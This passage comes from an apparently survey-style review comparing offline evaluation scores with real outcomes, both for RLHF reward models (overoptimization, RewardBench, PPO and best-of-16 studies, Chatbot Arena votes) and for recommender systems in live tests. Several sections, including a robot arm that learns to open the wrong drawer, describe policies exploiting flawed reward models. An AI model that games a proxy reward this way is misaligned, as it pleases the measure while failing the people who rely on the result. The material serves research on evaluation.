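| Language model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Best gain | Gain, ordinary choice | Gain, harm-aware choice |
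|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.26 | 2.19 | 2.19 |

Harm-aware accuracy selected the best reward model for both Llama models, made no difference for Qwen and did slightly worse for OLMo. Qwen was the only one of the four without instruction training, and its average score was evidently so low that few rejected answers fell below it. The two kinds of accuracy were nearly identical for Qwen but differed by 5 to 11 percentage points for the larger Llama model. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write, but this did not help consistently.

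Harm-aware accuracy can also be misleading. A reward model that scored every stored answer below the policy's average would get 100 percent, even if it ordered the answers badly. This could matter if a benchmark's answers come from models much weaker than the policy.

The effect of a reward model can depend heavily on the starting policy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, which agreed with the judge on 83 percent of the pairs, produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models for OLMo. For the smaller Llama model, it lowered the true reward by 1.9 points, while the other 12 raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. A GPT model that compared answers from before and after training preferred the trained Llama model's answers less than 1 percent of the time. Harm-aware accuracy was 85 percent for both policies, so it did not predict the different outcomes.

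These correlations are much lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The 13 reward models came from different developers, used different data, and had accuracies in a narrow range, from 78 to 86 percent. Choosing among them is closer to what a developer does when picking a reward model from a public leaderboard.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did even worse, with correlations below zero. Shang and colleagues had relabelled its answers with the same judge, so a different standard of quality cannot explain this. The reward model that scored highest on RewardBench 2, with 74 percent accuracy, produced the smallest gain of all 13 for OLMo and the second smallest for the smaller Llama model. The benchmark's prompts differ from those used in training, and Shang and colleagues consider such mismatches one of two main obstacles to better tests. The other is that a ranking of answers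 gives little information about how much better one is than another.

### Using overoptimization to design benchmarks

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead use such experiments to improve the stored test. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with many incorrect ones. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. The paper also recommends using chosen and rejected solutions that resemble each other, since a reward model can otherwise tell them apart by features unrelated to correctness.

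Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, extended this approach to benchmark design in general. They checked designs by how well the scores predict the degree of overoptimization, but they advise benchmark designers to treat that degree as a useful tool, not the end goal. Razin and colleagues' squeezed judge shows why. It always orders responses as the judge does, so it would do well in a test for overoptimization, but after one pass over the prompts it had improved the policy less than four of the five flawed proxies did.

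### When the judge is a reward model too

All these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the judge, not the gap between the judge and people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and a judge trained on their choices learns the same preference. Reward models also tend to resemble one another. If the judge and the proxy both overrate long answers, a policy that becomes wordier will seem to improve, and the experiment will miss some of the overoptimization that people would notice. This problem is especially likely in Wen and colleagues' experiments, because the judge and proxies started from the same language model and learned from mostly the same labels.

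The choice of judge appears to affect how reward models rank. For the smaller Llama model, Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different judge, the largest Llama-based reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The 13 reward models included five others from that series. These five ranked fifth to ninth by true gain when ArmoRM was the judge, but first to fifth when the judge came from their own series. Gains varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the exact order is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain why all five took the top places.

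Changing the judge also changed how well accuracy appeared to predict true gain. In the published results, the Spearman correlation between ordinary accuracy and true gain rises from −0.1 with ArmoRM to about 0.8 with the Skywork judge, and the correlation for harm-aware accuracy rises from 0.4 to about 0.9. This is partly because the five relatives of the Skywork judge both agree with it and train policies that it scores highly. Without them, the correlation for ordinary accuracy is about 0.5. The advantage of harm-aware accuracy over ordinary accuracy looks fairly robust, since it holds under both judges. A specific correlation between accuracy and outcome, such as 0.6, applies only to one judge and one set of proxies.

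### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In robotics, researchers can sometimes do without a judge, because a simulator records what happened. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied reward models that score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. In their main task, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 percent.

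Training with PPO against a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. With the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have thought the Robometer training run was healthy. Unlike in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, the true reward was still rising while this failure became more common.

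Robometer had also passed the usual offline test. That test measures how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is pairwise accuracy for pairs of one success and one failure. The result was 0.850. For wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, little better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17 percent of all failures, so the overall figure breaks down as follows:

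0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

The 0.914 figure is for the other failures, in which the robot mostly made little progress. These failures were easy to recognize and so numerous that they hid the problem.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule that follows from the mathematics of training with a KL penalty. An outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored no higher than success, but both scored far above the many attempts that achieved nothing, so training turned some of those attempts into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures.

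The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so they could test it before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a cube of a particular colour on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. They predicted which of three arrangements would lead training to favour the decoy. The share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

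The drawer result also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 attempts per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3 percent of the time, the policies trained against Robometer 24.2 percent and those trained on task completion 10.0 percent. Luo and colleagues then edited the images given to Robometer so that every object the instruction did not mention appeared in its original position. Moving the wrong drawer no longer raised the score. In simulation, training with these images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on task completion.

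A language model developer could apply the same rule by sorting a starting policy's answers into types, such as correct, evasive, and confident but wrong, and comparing each type's average score with those of the types it might replace. But someone must first recognize the types, and unlike the drawer-opening task, text answers have no simulator that records whether they succeeded.

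## Offline scores compared with live tests of recommenders

A company can score several recommenders on past data, run them live on its users and compare the results. Only a few companies and research groups have published such comparisons. Their findings range from a complete reversal of the offline ranking to 97 percent agreement.

### What Netflix used from its prize

The Netflix Prize offered $1 million for beating the root mean squared error (RMSE) of Netflix's own system, Cinematch, by 10 percent. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) describes what Netflix did with the entries. A year into the contest, the leading team had lowered the error by 8.43 percent with a blend of 107 algorithms. Netflix took the two best of these, which had RMSEs of 0.8914 and 0.8990 on their own and 0.88 together. Its engineers adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and put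 both into production.

The entry that won two years later blended hundreds of models. Netflix measured the extra accuracy of some of the entry's new methods and decided it didn't justify the engineering work. By then the company cared less about predicting ratings and more about which titles to show and in what order. Amatriain reports no live test of the winning blend, so the Prize is weak evidence that a lower RMSE fails to help users. It mainly shows that the last gains in an offline score can take more work than they seem to justify. Gomez-Uribe, in *Challenges and Limitations in the Offline and Online Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, a talk about Netflix's methods, warned that offline improvements don't necessarily lead to more engagement.

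### When popular items win offline and lose live

In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy on stored data from the Swiss news site but the worst with its live readers. Recommenders that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised the live click-through rate by up to 35 percent.

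*Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015) explains how offline and live results can differ. The offline test used visits without a recommender and counted how many of the readers' clicks each method predicted. Suppose 40 of 100 readers open the top story from the front page, and 5 would read a background article only if it were recommended. Offline, the top story scores 40 hits and the article scores none. In a live test, recommending the top story mostly reaches people who have already seen it, while recommending the article gains it 5 readers.

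A newer test had a similar outcome. Hauck, Huber and colleagues compared three personalized recommenders for two weeks in spring 2025 on ARD Mediathek, the video platform of a German public broadcaster (*Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, 2025).

| Recommender | nDCG offline | Click-through rate | Average share of a video watched | Recommendations among the 2% most popular items |
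|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.099 | 3.60% | 44.7% | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.095 | 3.60% | 45.3% | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.094 | 3.87% | 49.7% | 79.4% |

The order of the three methods by share watched is the reverse of their order by nDCG. The nearest-neighbour method, which recommends items similar to those a user has watched, had a significantly higher share watched than the other two, but the differences in click-through rate could be due to chance. The nearest-neighbour method trained in 14 minutes, while the neural network took almost four hours.

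Popularity may explain part of the reversal, since the live winner recommended the fewest popular items. Another possible cause is that ARD filtered the recommendations before showing them to live users. It removed videos that a user had already watched and news older than 48 hours, and it recommended only the first episode of a series. The offline test may have given credit for predicting later episodes, which the platform would never recommend.

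Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, tried to repair the offline score itself. They worked with the recommender company Recombee and ran five models on each of five sites, four of them shops and one a video service. They made two changes to ordinary recall. The recommender could use only what the user had done before the held-out item, and a hit on a popular item counted for less:

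weight of a hit = popularity^(−β)

With β = 0.3, an item 100 times as popular as another counts about a quarter as much. The model with the highest ordinary recall also had the highest live click-through rate in 12.9 percent of cases, less than the 20 percent expected from guessing. With the best version of the new metric, the top-scoring model had the highest live rate in 34.3 percent of cases, though stronger penalties on popularity did not always help.

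The researchers tried 14 list lengths on each of the five sites, so these percentages correspond to 9 and 24 of 70 cases. All 14 cases from a site depend on the same five live click rates, so the evidence comes from only five live comparisons. The researchers selected the best β from 21 values using the same live results. The direction of the effect fits what happened at swissinfo.ch, but the improvement would probably be smaller on new sites.

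Parajuli and colleagues give another reason to doubt that one correction will work everywhere. In one of the offline designs they checked against MovieLens users' judgments, the recommenders ranked each user's held-out films among 1,000 others, sampled so that popular films appeared more often. A recommender then gains little by favouring popular films, because most of the competing films are popular too. Compared with ranking the whole catalogue, this design raised Kendall's tau from 0.21 to 0.28 for top-ten lists, a difference within the margin of error, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18 for top-100 lists. They found no offline design that was best for every purpose.

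### The right order with the wrong distances

Docear, a free program that researchers use to organize papers in mind maps, recommends new papers from a collection of 1.8 million. In *A Comparison of Offline Evaluations, Online Evaluations, and User Studies*, Beel and Langer (2015) compared three ways of choosing these recommendations. The first looked for words from the user's mind map, the second looked for papers with the same citations, and the third gave everyone a fixed list of works on academic writing. For the offline test, they removed the paper a user had added most recently and checked whether it appeared among the top ten recommendations.

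| Method | Removed paper found in top ten | Click-through rate | Average rating (1 to 5) | Recommendations saved with reference details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 6.21% | 6.53% | 2.91 | 0.53% |
| Citations | 0.41% | 5.25% | 2.48 | 0.52% |
| Fixed list | 0.03% | 4.11% | 2.10 | 0.02% |

All four measures rank the methods in the same order. But the word method scored 15 times as high as the citation method offline and received only 1.24 times as many clicks per recommendation. The offline test counts only one paper as correct, while a live user may find many others useful. The fixed list almost never contained the removed paper, yet people clicked on the list's papers fairly often. They rarely saved them to cite later, so for this method the offline score matched lasting use better than it matched clicks.

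The offline test was less reliable for choosing settings. Docear found the removed paper most often when it described a user's interests with 101 to 250 words, but users clicked most when it used 26 to 100 words. Following the offline result would have led to 28 percent fewer clicks per recommendation. Whether users had asked for recommendations mattered even more than the method. They clicked on 9.1 percent of the recommendations they had asked for and 3.7 percent of those that appeared automatically. The offline test did not distinguish between these two cases.

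Across all these comparisons, nDCG had a correlation of 0.28 with click-through rate and 0.67 with users' ratings. Beel and Langer conclude that offline tests are probably unsuitable for research-paper recommenders. The correlation with ratings suggests that these tests may still have some value when how useful people find a paper matters more than whether they click on it.

### A travel agency tests good and bad recommenders

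Most companies test only promising recommenders on live users. In *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, Peska and Vojtas (2020) deliberately included bad ones in a month-long test at a Czech travel agency. They built 800 variants from three ways of finding similar tours: by the order people viewed them, by their descriptions, and by attributes such as destination and price. The variants also differed in how they used a visitor's history and whether they promoted new or varied tours.

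Peska and Vojtas scored all 800 variants on 18 offline metrics of accuracy, novelty and diversity. The metrics conflicted so much that for about two thirds of the variants, no other variant was at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. They chose 12 variants for the live test, picking from the best and worst on each metric.

The best and worst of the 12 recommenders tested live had almost the same offline accuracy. Both compared tours by their attributes and had an nDCG of 0.21, while one had an MRR of 0.15 and the other 0.14. Among visitors who had viewed one to five tours, the better recommender had a click-through rate of 1.12 percent and the worse one 0.56 percent. The worse recommender avoided tours the visitor had already viewed, so 96 percent of its suggestions were new to the visitor, compared with 80 percent for the better one. Peska and Vojtas suspect that this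 was too much novelty, since people often trust a list more if it contains something familiar. The two recommenders also weighted a visitor's history differently, so novelty may not explain the gap.

That single failure strongly affects any summary of the experiment. In the published results for these visitors, the Spearman correlation between MRR and click-through rate is about 0.3 for all 12 recommenders and 0.6 without the worst one. Chance also affects the results substantially, because the test produced 928 clicks, or about 77 per recommender, and a count of that size typically varies by about 11 percent by chance.

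The relation between accuracy and clicks also depended on how many tours a person had viewed. Recommenders with better ranking scores tended to get more clicks from people who had viewed one or two tours, but fewer from people who had viewed 16 or more. Recommendations of unfamiliar tours did better with the more experienced group, who may already have seen the obvious choices. Choosing one recommender by an offline score averaged over everyone therefore can't suit both groups.

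### Search rankings at Amazon

The strongest agreement between offline scores and live tests comes from product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of rankers at Amazon using interleaving, which merges the results of two rankers into one list, shows the list to a customer and measures which ranker did better. Interleaving needs far fewer customers than an A/B test because each customer sees results from both rankers, so differences between two groups of people can't distort the result. The live metric was the number of units customers bought.

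For the offline test, the researchers replayed about two million queries soon after customers typed them. They scored the rankers with 36 metrics, all versions of either nDCG or a simpler average that weights all top positions equally. The definition of a relevant product mattered most. The table shows how often the better ranker had the higher nDCG for the top ten products.

| Offline measure of relevance | 101 pairs with a significant live difference | All 114 pairs |
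|---|---|---|
| Whether, or how many units, the customer bought after this query | 97% | 94% |
| How likely customers in general are to buy the product after the same query | 77–78% | 73–75% |

The best metrics were right for 98 of the 101 clear pairs and 9 of the 13 pairs whose live difference could be due to chance, for a total of 107 out of 114. The pairs involve only 113 different rankers, so many pairs share a ranker and the results are not fully independent.

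Statistically significant offline differences did not always match the live results. With purchase likelihood as the measure of relevance, nDCG scores differed significantly in more than 99 percent of ranker pairs, but the wrong ranker scored higher in more than a fifth of the pairs with a clear live difference. With two million queries, an offline test can give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Spotify's offline estimates had the same problem.

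### One model that serves five groups

Building and running many separate recommenders for a matched comparison is expensive. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, avoided this at the German online shop OTTO by training one model that can behave like many. The model has two aims, to predict which product a visitor will click next and to predict whether the visitor will order it. In training, it receives two random weights that add up to 1 and minimizes

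weight for clicks × error on clicks + weight for orders × error on orders

The model also takes the weights as input, so it learns to behave differently for each setting. After training, engineers can get recommendations aimed mostly at clicks or mostly at orders by changing only the weights. Wilm and Normann assigned a different pair of weights to each of five random groups of visitors for two weeks in 2024. For a model with only one aim, they suggest adding an artificial second aim that pushes its predictions towards treating all products alike. This produces a series of worse recommenders to compare.

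The offline evaluation used two metrics. Recall was the share of test clicks for which the clicked product was among the model's top 20. Order density, a new metric, was the share of those predicted clicks that led to an order. If 300 of 1,000 clicked products are in the top 20 and visitors ordered 15 of the 300, recall is 30 percent and order density is 5 percent. Their product is 1.5 percent, the share of all test clicks that the model predicted and that led to an order.

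Recall predicted the live click-through rate, order density predicted the share of clicks that led to a purchase, and recall multiplied by order density predicted units sold. A 1 percent increase in recall went with 0.9 percent more clicks but 0.2 percent fewer purchases per click. The net effect was about 0.7 percent more purchases per recommendation, so OTTO gained by giving up some order density for recall.

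The test treated 26.5 million displayed recommendations as separate observations, which makes these relations look very certain, but they come from only five settings of one model. OTTO can use the results to set the weights in this model. A comparison with a different kind of model could turn out differently.

### Predicting live results from several offline scores

If no single metric is enough, a regression can learn from past live tests how much weight each one deserves. Maksai and colleagues proposed this for news sites:

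predicted click-through rate = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × diversity + w₃ × coverage + w₄ × serendipity

Diversity measures how much recommendations differ from one another, coverage measures how much of the catalogue the recommender uses, and serendipity measures whether recommendations are both unexpected and useful. The researchers calculated each metric and the click-through rate for ten-minute intervals. They fitted the weights on one period and used them to predict the click-through rate in the next. The table shows the typical prediction error in hundredths of a percentage point.

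| Prediction from | swissinfo.ch | Yahoo | Le Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant click-through rate | 4.58 | 2.45 | 10.01 |
| Accuracy alone | 5.04 | 2.90 | 5.38 |
| All four metrics | 2.03 | 1.79 | 2.35 |

On two of the three sites, accuracy alone gave worse predictions than assuming nothing would change. The four metrics together did much better. For Yahoo, the researchers simulated the live results from a log of randomly chosen articles, so only the other two provide live data.

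This regression predicts how one recommender's click rate will vary over time, which is easier than predicting which of two recommenders will get the higher click rate. It also needs live data from that recommender. The regression's weights differed between sites and between recommenders, and Maksai and colleagues found no formula that worked for all of them. The regression was still useful in a live test of four mixtures of a popularity list and a personalized recommender, where it usually showed correctly whether relying more or less on popularity would bring more clicks.

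Peska and Vojtas attempted the harder task of predicting results for recommenders that had never run live. They had only 36 data points, one for each of 12 recommenders at each of three levels of visitor experience. They used LASSO, a form of regression that helps when data are scarce by setting the weights of less useful inputs to zero. When they predicted each point from the other 35, the regression explained 42 percent of the variation in click-through rate.

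The offline metrics may not explain all of this success. The visitor's level of experience was also an input, and experienced visitors clicked less whichever recommender they saw. Also, when the researchers left out one point, the data still included the same recommender's results for the other two groups of visitors.

Peska and Vojtas checked the regression more fairly in a second live test. They used it to pick recommenders from all 800 variants and ran them against the best one from the first test. The picks had a click-through rate of 0.69 percent, against 0.64 percent for the previous best. The difference was not statistically significant, so the picks seemed about as good but not demonstrably better.

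### What separates agreement from disagreement

The matched studies differ in many ways at once.

| Service | Systems run live | Live data | How the offline order fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| swissinfo.ch | 3 in the data Maksai and colleagues describe | 168,000 clicks | best became worst |
| ARD Mediathek | 3, plus 2 simple baselines | 109,318 users | reversed for share watched |
| Recombee's five sites | 5 per site | about 31,000 to 344,000 users per site | ordinary recall rarely picked the winner |
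| Docear | 3 | 4,700 users | same order |
| Travel agency | 12 | 4,287 users | depended on metric and visitor |
| Amazon | 113 | billions of queries | 97% of clear pairs correct |
| OTTO | 5 settings of one model | 26.5 million recommendations | right when metric matched goal |

How well offline scores predict live results probably depends on the user's task. Someone who searches for a product has said what they want, and a purchase is good evidence that the product met that need. On a news site or video platform, a recommendation is useful if it leads people to something they would otherwise have missed, but a log mostly records what they found anyway. But OTTO's recommendations didn't answer a search query, and their live results still followed the offline scores. Peska and Vojtas also describe a 2017 job recommendation contest in which most teams that did well offline did well live.

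The evidence is strongest for the choice of metric, because two studies changed only the metric. At Amazon, replacing purchases with purchase likelihood lowered agreement on the same 101 pairs from 97 to about 77 percent. At OTTO, higher recall went with more clicks and fewer purchases per click. In both, the offline metric worked best when it counted the same kind of event as the live one. Amazon's 97 percent is partly a result of this match, and it doesn't show that offline purchases would predict whether customers return next year.

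Amazon's results suggest that large differences are easier to detect than small ones, since 98 of 101 clear pairs were right but only 9 of the 13 unclear ones were. At ARD, the offline scores of the three recommenders were within about 5 percent of each other, so their order may have meant little. But even a large difference can be misleading if the test is biased. At swissinfo.ch, the offline test rewarded popularity and so ranked the worst strategy first.

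Similar recommenders share many of the same offline errors, which cancel when their scores are compared. This is also why inverse propensity scoring works best for similar policies. But similar recommenders also tend to differ less in quality, which makes the better one harder to identify. All five models on each Recombee site used the same basic method, and choosing by ordinary recall still failed to find the best one.

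### Which systems and results become visible

With three systems, an uninformative offline test still has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the live order exactly and a 1 in 6 chance of reversing it. Docear's agreement and ARD's reversal are therefore weak evidence about recommenders in general, although each study had enough users to measure its own systems fairly well. Kasalický and colleagues also note that such studies are scarce and that most cover a single service.

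Engineers usually run live tests only on systems that score well offline, which makes offline scores look less predictive than they are. Suppose offline scores and live results have a correlation of 0.7 across all candidates, and both follow normal distributions. If engineers test only the top tenth by offline score, the spread of offline scores shrinks to 41 percent of what it was, and the correlation among the tested systems falls to about 0.37. The offline test may have served its main purpose of removing bad candidates, but comparing offline and live results for only the remaining systems doesn't measure that benefit. The travel agency's test partly avoided this problem by including variants with some of the worst offline scores, but deliberately choosing extremes can make a correlation look stronger than it would be among typical candidates.

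Publication bias could distort the record in either direction. Surprising reversals make better papers than routine confirmations, but companies have reasons to publish metrics that work and leave out those that don't. Most of these studies were done by researchers with a stake in the recommender or the new metric. The older studies tested earlier generations of recommenders, but the ARD and OTTO tests of 2024 and 2025 were also split, with one reversal and one agreement. Most of the tests ran for two weeks to a month, which is too short to show whether a live gain would last.

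## Reward model benchmarks compared with the policies trained on them

Since 2024, several groups have also used reward models to train language models, or to choose among a language model's answers, and checked whether a higher offline benchmark score led to better answers. Most judged the answers by tests with known solutions or by another language model's ratings. Only one of the studies below ranked its trained models by ordinary users' votes.

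In early studies, higher reward model accuracy did not reliably lead to better policies. According to Malik and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models with different benchmark accuracies performed about equally well in PPO. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, reported the same year that moderately accurate reward models trained better question-answering models than highly accurate ones. Rafailov and colleagues showed that year that methods without a separate reward model can overoptimize too. Larger comparisons have since shown that the value of a benchmark score depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

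### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and checked it against real people's preferences. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each copy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the "chosen" answer and was paired with a "rejected" one picked at random from the ranking. They trained the copies on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The reward model scores answers only once, before training starts, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit it than in PPO.

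The nine trained models were then tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes on them and a few unmodified models. The table shows the scores, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. It also shows one of the benchmark's offline metrics, which is how often the reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one.

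| Reward model | Accuracy on correct and incorrect answers | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
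| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine produced no improvement that voters could detect, and the largest reward model came last. The best result was a lead of 38 points over the original model, which corresponds to winning only about 55 percent of votes.

The benchmark applies 12 metrics in 12 domains. Seven metrics measure agreement with 16,038 earlier Arena votes across seven prompt categories, and five measure how well a reward model recognizes correct answers on five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Simple accuracy on the earlier votes predicted the Arena scores best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness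 in any one category.

Some of the more elaborate metrics were useless for predicting the outcome. One compared the reward model's overall ranking of 20 language models with the voters' ranking, and it had almost no correlation with the outcome. Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 67 percent of individual votes, yet its ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking. Most errors on single answers cancel out in such a ranking, but they still affect DPO because it learns from single answers.

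With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The choice of metric adds to the uncertainty because there are 74 combinations to choose from (seven metrics in seven categories and five metrics on five tests). If all 74 were unrelated to the outcome and to each other, the highest correlation would still reach about 0.75 half the time. The real metrics overlap heavily, which makes a high correlation by chance less likely, but 0.77 is probably still too high. A single reward model can also have a large effect. Without Athene-RM-70B, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score in the table above falls from about 0.6 to 0.3.

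The benchmark also had an advantage that few others would have, because the stored votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Amazon's best offline metrics had a similar advantage. RewardBench, the benchmark's main rival, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. However, Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and selecting models by their benchmark scores hides much of the benchmark's predictive value, as similar selection does in live tests of recommenders.

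### The same reward models in best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on far more reward models. For best-of-n sampling, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model with no preference training yet, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The average test result of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score.

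That figure comes from favourable conditions. The 113 reward models ranged from very poor to excellent, and many were variants that Malik and colleagues had trained from a few base models and datasets. They had also tried generating the answers with stronger language models, but rejected these because so many of the 16 answers were correct that choosing among them made little difference. A developer with a strong model may therefore see a weaker relation, and would also gain less from a better reward model.

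The PPO experiments trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tests. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1. Three of the reward models were deliberately made bad by including reversed preferences in their training data. Nine others were built on the policy's own starting model or a later version of it, and had learned from preferences on similar prompts. These nine had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all ended between 59.5 and 60.7. The remaining five were built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or had learned only from a different dataset. They had some of the highest benchmark scores, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 58.5.

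Malik and colleagues published the scores of all 17, so the two uses can be compared directly. The table shows Pearson correlations with the RewardBench 2 score, calculated from those figures.

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 14, without the three deliberately bad ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Nine that match the policy | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The correlation in the PPO experiment is thus strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on whether it includes three reward models that no developer would use. The worst of the three has the largest effect, because its policy fell to 38.0. Without that reward model, the correlation for the other 16 is only 0.2. The best-of-16 correlation is positive in every row, but it also depends partly on extreme cases. Among the nine matched reward models, it drops from 0.71 to about 0.35 without the lowest scorer.

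The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 (72.6) was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but in PPO it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. The lowest-scoring of the nine matched reward models was among the worst at choosing answers but raised the policy's score by 6.1 points.

Part of the plateau may come from how Malik and colleagues measured the outcome. They tried several training settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint, the best version of the policy saved during training. A policy that peaks at 60 and then collapses therefore gets the same score as one that stays at 60. This hides much of the harm from overoptimization, and much of the difference between reward models, from the results. The policy may also have been close to the limit of what it could learn from these prompts, since the version of Tulu trained on the same preferences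 with DPO scored 60.3. Tests with known answers can also miss differences in tone, judgement or honesty that people would notice. None of this explains why the five mismatched reward models did worse.

The developer would not have seen the problem in the other benchmarks. Among the 14 usable reward models, the correlation with PPO results is about −0.8 for the original RewardBench and −0.7 for RM-Bench, which tests whether style biases a reward model's scores. For Preference Proxy Evaluations, it is −0.7 for the part on correct answers and −0.3 for the part on human votes. These results are not independent evidence, because the benchmarks rank the 17 reward models similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.89 between any two.

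### A reward model from another family

Seven of the 14 usable reward models were trained with the same learning rate and a single pass over their data, so they differ mainly in base model and dataset. The Tulu dataset contains comparisons on the kinds of prompt used in the PPO training, and Skywork is a separate collection.

| Base model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
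|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two runs) | Tulu | 58.9 and 60.0 | 53.0 and 53.6 | 60.3 and 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two runs) | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1 and 72.6 | 55.7 and 56.4 | 55.8 and 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the data held fixed, replacing the reward model's Tulu base with Llama Instruct raised the benchmark score and improved best-of-16, but lowered the PPO result by 3 to 6 points. Both base models descend from Llama 3.1 8B. A more distantly related base model might do more harm, but Malik and colleagues excluded reward models whose tokenizer differed from the policy's. The gap remained when they repeated the PPO runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty.

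It is less clear why the base model matters so much. In a separate test with answers from eight language models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model or its family. Low reward variance or poor accuracy on the policy's own answers could also slow training. A simpler possibility is that the Llama-based reward models are bad for PPO with any policy, which Malik and colleagues can't exclude because they trained only one. A fairer test would train a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model and see whether the order reverses.

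Other experiments suggest that a shared base model helps but is not essential. In Frick and colleagues' study, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best Llama model despite coming from an unrelated model family. They trained with DPO, which may be more forgiving than PPO.

### Benchmarks built for one purpose

A general benchmark may fail to predict how policies perform after PPO because it tests the wrong things. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a narrower benchmark, which tests whether a reward model can find the one answer among four that suits a particular culture. Its prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms from ten cultures. They used 20 reward models for best-of-16 sampling and 17 for training with GRPO, then tested the results on cultural and multilingual questions.

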